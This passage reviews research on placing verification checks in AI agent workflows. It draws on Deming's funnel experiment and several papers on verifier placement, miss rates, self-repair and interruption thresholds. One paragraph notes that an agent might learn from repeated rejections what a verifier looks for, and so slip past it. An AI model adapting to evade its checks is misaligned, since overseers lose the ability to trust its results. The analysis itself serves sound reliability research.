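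Write e(k) for the random scatter of drop k, with variance σ². If the funnel stays over the target, the marble misses by e(k). Suppose instead that the operator moves the funnel from its current position by the opposite of each miss. After drop k, the funnel then stands exactly −e(k) from the target, and the next marble misses by

z(k+1) = e(k+1) − e(k)

Moving the funnel to compensate for each miss adds the last drop's random error to the next drop's. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². Pyzdek notes in *Tampering effects and diagnosis* that such a process still looks stable, so the extra variance can go unnoticed indefinitely. Smaller adjustments add less variance. If the operator moves the funnel by a share w of each miss, the variance is 2σ²/(2 − w), which is only 11% above the minimum for w = 0.2.

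Other rules are worse. If the operator places the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, the marbles wander away from the target like a random walk. The same thing happens when a worker matches each new piece to the previous one instead of to the original specification.

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that Deming's advice rarely applies to continuous industrial processes, where active control has worked very well for decades. Conditions in these processes drift, so the last deviation helps predict the next one. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), in *The Funnel Experiment*, report this limit and a later proposal by Box and Kramer that operators adjust a process only after a statistical signal that it has changed.

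Repairing a particular error in an agent's files is not tampering in Deming's sense, because an uncorrected file affects later steps, while a marble's miss in his funnel experiment does not itself affect the next drop. The funnel is a better comparison for feedback that changes how the agent does all its later work, such as when a builder adds a new rule to the agent's instructions after every failed run, or the agent records a general lesson in its memory after every rejection. If the failures come from a stable 5% error rate, each new rule responds to chance and may make other steps worse. If they come from a real change, such as an updated tool that now rejects a familiar command, a new rule is the right response.

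## Methods for placing checks in agent runs, and the assumptions they keep

Several proposed methods for placing checks in agent runs each relax some of the factory model's five assumptions and keep the others. In real runs, though, the assumptions can fail together.

Many of these methods represent an agent's work as a graph instead of a line. Each node is an action, such as a model call or a test, and each edge leads to a later action that uses its result. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reviews 77 works on designing such graphs and treats verifier placement as one design choice among many.

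### Ranking steps by the damage an error does

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides which workflow steps to check, which verifier to use for each, and what the agents should do while a check runs.

To rank the steps, the researchers run a workflow with the models' randomness turned off and record the final result. They then damage one step and rerun everything after it. The damage is a changed instruction (29% of cases), missing context from earlier steps (19%) or a faulty output (53%). These proportions come from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems. A step's vulnerability is the average loss of accuracy in the final result when that step is damaged.

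In more than 15,000 runs of over 100 workflows, faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did less because later steps often corrected them, though steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps, starting with those that have the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

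Fault injection measures how much damage an error does, but not how often a step goes wrong. Suppose an error in the first step lowers accuracy by 80 points and occurs in 1% of runs, while an error in a middle step lowers it by 30 points and occurs in 10%. The expected loss is 0.8 points for the first step and 3 points for the middle one, yet Sherlock would give the first step priority. A builder should rank steps by vulnerability multiplied by measured error rate.

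Sherlock then chooses among five kinds of verifier, such as a critique by the same model, a critique by a larger model and a vote among several answers. It scores each verifier by

utility = accuracy gain − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the user will pay for accuracy. A small trained model predicts the best verifier from the text of the task. The choice matters because verifiers can cost up to 53 times as much as the step they check, and some lower accuracy. On one set of tool-using tasks, a judge model that merged several answers into a new one cut accuracy from 65.8% to 39.7%, while the same model raised it to 71.4% by selecting one of the existing answers.

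While a check is pending, Sherlock starts the later steps that can finish before the check does. If the verifier changes the output substantially, the system discards those steps and redoes them. It uses word overlap to decide whether a change is substantial in text and tool tasks, but always redoes the steps in code and maths, where overlap was no better than chance at telling whether two answers were equivalent. If the verifier leaves the output essentially unchanged with probability m, the expected waste is

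(1 − m) × cost of the steps and checks run ahead

Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over three benchmarks, compared with no verification. Continuing the run before checks finished shortened the average time to a fully verified result by 22% on instruction tasks, 31% on maths and 49% on code. Sherlock's verification cost 26% less than that of a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. The workflows used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model much weaker than today's best, so a stronger agent would probably gain less accuracy from the same checks.

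In the ten-step run, if a check takes as long as two steps, the plan with checks after steps 5 and 10 takes 18.1 units of time on average. If the agent runs ahead, continuing to work during the first check, the time falls to 16.1 but the total work rises from 18.1 to 18.7. With a mixture of easy and hard runs, the average number of wasted steps rises from 0.6 to 2.7, because a hard run fails the first check 13 times on average. Using one fixed value of m for every run misses this difference. A harness can avoid most of the waste by not running ahead again after a check rejects the work.

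### Finding the step that caused a failure

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi uses checks for a different purpose, to learn from many runs which step is responsible for failures. Suppose a builder sees only whether each run of H steps succeeded and wants to know whether step t usually goes right. Write Δ² for the difference between the work after a good step t and the work after a bad one. Emadi measures it by the χ²-divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Each later step blurs the difference, leaving at most a share η of it, so the difference that reaches the outcome is at most

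η^(H − t) × Δ²

The number of runs needed to detect the difference therefore grows exponentially with the distance from step t to the end. With n runs, a builder can only evaluate steps within a critical horizon of about

ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the outcome. With a million runs and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 steps for η = 0.7.

An intermediate check restarts the decay of information, so only the distance to the next check matters. If η is the same at every step, equal spacing is optimal because it minimizes the longest gap. If η varies, the builder should place each check as far ahead as the number of runs allows, which puts checks closer together where information fades fastest. In simulated 20-step chains with three checks, equal spacing gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than front-loaded, back-loaded or random placement.

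Equal spacing is also best in the factory model when all steps are alike, but there it minimises expected cost, whereas Emadi's schedule minimises the error in attributing a failure to a step. Emadi's formulas leave out the damage D from a wrong result, and the price of a check matters only as part of the cost of collecting data.

When an agent repairs some of its own errors, attributing failures can take more checks while minimising expected cost takes fewer. In the two-state chain with a step error of 0.05, η is 0.95 if errors persist, but about 0.73 if the agent repairs a tenth of its errors at each step. For n × Δ² = 1,000, this repair shortens the critical horizon from about 135 steps to 22. A builder who wants to meet both objectives should run the extra checks on saved copies after the run, where they can't interrupt the agent.

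Emadi also considers taking several samples from the same starting point. If the outcomes of W samples have correlation ρ, they are worth

W / (1 + (W − 1) × ρ)

independent samples, which never exceeds 1/ρ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ρ was about 0.49 for a language model, so the formula's limit is two independent samples. The measured limit was 2.2.

This limit applies to what one starting point can show about runs in general. Attempts from one saved copy are independent given that copy, so running more of them gives a more precise estimate of the chance of success from there. The correlation of 0.49 probably arises largely because some problems are harder than others.

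### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested checks in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The agents in turn extract figures, calculate ratios, write a narrative and review it, and each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text. The researchers planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output across 140 questions about company filings.

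The false figures became harder to spot as later agents turned them into calculations and prose. GPT-4o, judging without the original documents, flagged 72.0% of them in the first agent's output but 50.9% in the final report. The detection probability d(g) of a latent error rises with its age g, but for these figures it fell, so checking early is better.

In another experiment, the researchers compared no checks, one check at the end, and a check at each of the three handoffs:

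| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a planted false claim | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the tool, since every check used the same program. But the check at the end was designed only to flag false claims after the last agent had finished, so it could not correct them. The handoff checks sent corrections to the next agent, so the gap of 42 percentage points combines the effects of checking early and of correcting errors at all. A fairer comparison would have the end check return a rejected report to an earlier agent.

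Rated quality also fell with the handoff checks. In 87 of the 266 cases in which a check caught a false figure, the next agent did not supply the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. The rating measures internal consistency, so removing a false figure does not raise it. The rating is also noisy. Reports that went through the end check scored 0.28 higher than unchecked ones, even though that check could not change them.

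The researchers recommend checking the first handoff before the others, because the check there caught 75.4% of the false claims, compared with 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. These percentages appear to be shares of all 346 claims, including the many that agents had already removed after earlier checks. As shares of the claims present at each handoff, they are about 78%, 74% and 43%, which is a much smaller decline.

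Singh and Pawar's formula multiplies the miss rates of the three checks and predicts that 10.6% of false claims get past all of them, but 23.1% did. Running the same program three times doesn't catch errors that every run misses for the same reason, and neither does running copies of one model. The program also compared figures with trusted reference values, which most harnesses don't have.

### Checks that use time and tokens

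Zhou and colleagues apply a recursion like the factory's to a user supervising an agent, and measure the user's time. When the user finds a wrong result, they return to the last confirmed step and inspect the following steps one by one until they find the first mistake. The agent then redoes the work from that step rather than from the last passed check. Zhou and colleagues let each step have its own success rate, but they assume that an error never repairs itself and that the user always notices a wrong state.

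The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of the participants preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer. All the compared tasks contained a planted error, although at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none. Extra confirmations only add time to those runs, so the average reduction in ordinary use would be smaller.

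The optimal spacing formula from Zhao and colleagues assumes a fixed cost per check, which suits a test suite better than a model that must read everything since the last check. They note that if the cost rises in proportion to the number of steps examined, the best plan is to check every step. In the ten-step run, at 0.4 per step examined, a check covering five steps costs 2, as before. Checking after every step brings the total cost to 14.7, compared with 18.1 for checks after steps 5 and 10.

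Zhao and colleagues also derived a bound that does not need independent errors. If the probability of an error at each step always stays between a lower and an upper limit, whatever happened before, the expected cost lies between the costs at those limits. With limits of 1% and 41%, the step error rates for easy and hard runs, the expected cost of the two-check plan lies between 14.7 and 195.8, too wide a range to help choose a plan. They report that error rates varied sharply between points in their arithmetic chains, so a single pooled rate did not describe the data. Even so, the rule they had fixed in advance chose the lowest-cost reliable policy on 100 new chains, and the policy's predicted cost of 25.2 matched the measured cost.

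A check can also leave the agent with fewer resources. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models each handoff with a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This budget covers a summary, the next agent's work, the verifier and one retry. The check is certain to help if the verified step is at least as reliable as an unverified one that spends the verifier's and the retry's tokens on the work itself. A high catch rate doesn't guarantee this. In the factory model, adding a check doesn't change c(j) or p(j), but under a fixed budget each check lowers p(j).

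### The methods compared

| Method | Errors are independent | Errors persist | Errors are visible when made | Verifier's mistakes are unrelated | Later work is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ro and colleagues | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Partly | Partly |
| Emadi | Drops | Drops | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
| Singh and Pawar | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
| Zhou and colleagues | Partly | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
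| Zhao and colleagues | Partly | Keeps | Keeps | Partly | Keeps |
| Anand and Singh | Partly | Keeps | Keeps | Partly | Keeps |

The entries describe each method's formulas, which sometimes rely on stronger assumptions than the experiments do. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, for example, 39% of the false claims disappeared without any check, but their formula has no term for this.

Ro and colleagues measure each verifier's net effect on accuracy, including any correct work it spoils and any errors it shares with the agent. Because they measure one step at a time, they can't tell whether checks at different steps miss the same errors or whether feedback changes how an agent does its later work. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the success rates as results come in, which would let the schedule respond to a hard run, but their user study kept the rates fixed. Zhao and colleagues allow several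 checks of one attempt to share mistakes, provided the builder has measured how often they all accept wrong work. In Anand and Singh's model of a tool that degrades without notice, error rates and miss rates may both depend on the tool's hidden condition.

The table shows that no method drops all five assumptions. Emadi drops the most, but for the purpose of attribution.

### When several assumptions fail together

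When errors are correlated, it is better to check early if the harness can change its plan afterwards, because the result shows whether the run is likely to be hard. In the ten-step example with easy and hard runs, if the harness switches to checking every step after any rejection, the best place for the middle check is after step 4. Moving it to after step 5 adds less than 0.1 to the cost.

Latent errors are a reason to check later, but the delay before they become visible does less harm when errors are correlated. If errors become visible after three steps, a check after step 5 catches 65% of hard runs because most of them go wrong almost immediately. It misses 39% of the runs that are wrong at step 5, compared with 57% when errors are independent.

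Self-repair makes mid-run checks less valuable, whether early or late, provided that hard runs also repair their errors. The next table gives the average cost of three plans for the ten-step run when 90% of runs are easy and 10% are hard. In the last two rows, easy runs repair an error with probability 0.1 at each step.

| Repair probability per step | One check, after step 10 | Checks after steps 5 and 10 | Checks after steps 2, 4, 7 and 10 |
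|---|---|---|---|
| No repair in any run | 246.7 | 32.8 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 in hard runs | 54.4 | 29.1 | 23.5 |
| 0.1 in hard runs | 17.6 | 19.5 | 22.1 |

A single check at the end is the best of these plans if hard runs repair errors as often as easy ones, because self-repair then removes most of the extra loss from correlated errors. The plan with four checks is still the best if hard runs repair errors only a tenth as often. The evidence favours the second case, since Li and Cai's small model made more mistakes on customer-service tasks than on its other tasks and fully corrected very few of those runs. A builder who measures one average repair rate could therefore drop the checks that hard runs need most.

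A verifier built from the agent's own model weakens the argument for early checks. With a perfect check, a pass at step 5 lowers the probability that the run is hard from 10% to 0.8%, but if the verifier misses 28% of wrong work in every run, the probability falls only to 3.7%. If hard runs are hard because the model misunderstands the task, the verifier may make the same mistake and miss, for example, 80% of the errors in those runs. A pass then lowers the probability only to 8.6%, so it gives almost no information about whether the run is hard. A verifier that doesn't use the agent's model is most useful at the early check, because the result determines how closely the harness monitors the rest of the run.

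Self-repair can also make a human verifier less reliable. In three cooking-game trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants noticed that the result was wrong but did not find the original mistake, because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

The effect of feedback depends on self-repair too. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a threshold for interrupting an agent during a run. If interrupting rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and derails a share d of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the probability of failure is above

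d / (r + d)

When one attempt at writing code leaves nothing to rescue, r is close to 0 and the threshold is close to 1. In a test of this case, a Qwen model failed on 90% of its attempts, but adding a message did not change the success rate, and going back lowered it by 2.2 percentage points.

Self-repair lowers the probability that a run with an error will fail. In the ten-step run with a repair probability of 0.1, only 63% of the runs rejected at step 5 will go on to fail, even if the check is always right about whether a run contains an error. If interruptions rescue 30% of failing runs and derail 10% of the others, interrupting helps on balance when the probability of failure is above 25%, so the harness should interrupt. If they derail 50% of the others, that threshold rises to 62.5%, and interrupting after a correct rejection gains almost nothing.

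### What a larger state variable can absorb

To handle several failed assumptions at once, the recursion must track the probability of each condition the run could be in, as well as the position of the last passed check. With a three-step detection delay, the work can be sound, contain an error that the verifier can eventually detect and that is 0, 1, 2 or at least 3 steps old, or contain an error the verifier can never detect. Each of these six conditions can occur in an easy or a hard run, which makes twelve in total. The harness must update all twelve probabilities after every step and check, and keep a separate set for each saved copy it might return to.

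A computer can handle this for short runs. Each step has three possible outcomes (no check, a pass or a rejection), so a ten-step run has at most 3^10 = 59,049 histories before counting retries, and a limit on retries keeps the total finite. Runs of hundreds of steps require approximations, such as rounding the probabilities or looking only a few checks ahead.

Measuring the repair rate and the hazard is harder, because the builder needs to know how they vary together across runs. Their averages don't show whether errors are repaired less often in hard runs.

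| Failures that occur together | What the recursion must track | Data that can supply the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors and self-repair | Whether the run is hard and whether the work is wrong | Repeated, uninterrupted runs with a saved copy after every step |
| Latent errors and self-repair | The age of an error and whether it is likely to last | The same runs, with each verifier run on every copy afterwards |
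| Shared-model verifier and any of these | Whether the error is invisible to the verifier | The same copies, examined by a person or a trusted test |
| Retries that repeat mistakes and any of these | Which attempts have failed, and why | Live retries, some with a cleared context |
| Feedback that changes the agent and any of these | Which messages the agent has received | Live runs with checks at randomly chosen steps |

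The first three rows need no live checks. The last two need experiments on live runs because a recorded run can't show what the agent would have done after a rejection it never received, and a larger state variable can't supply that information.

Some effects may not fit into a state variable of manageable size. If an agent learns from repeated rejections what a verifier looks for, the miss rate changes in a way that depends on the content of each message. Anand and Singh say that a policy that learns a verifier's reliability as it goes, or allows for delayed consequences, needs a different state model and a new dynamic programme. Their only trial with real models was too small to measure such effects. It had four tasks, all of which the agent solved with and without a self-check, and eight claims, all of which the verifier judged correctly.

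Measuring interactions takes many live runs. A builder needs about 1,500 runs with a check and 1,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 60% to 65%. The builder needs about 2,900 runs in each of four groups, or nearly 12,000 in total, to detect a five-point difference in the check's benefit between an agent that starts each retry with a cleared context and one that doesn't. In the comparison of 17 feedback designs by Zhang and colleagues, each average came from roughly 600 runs. Running the same tasks in every group lowers the number needed because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.
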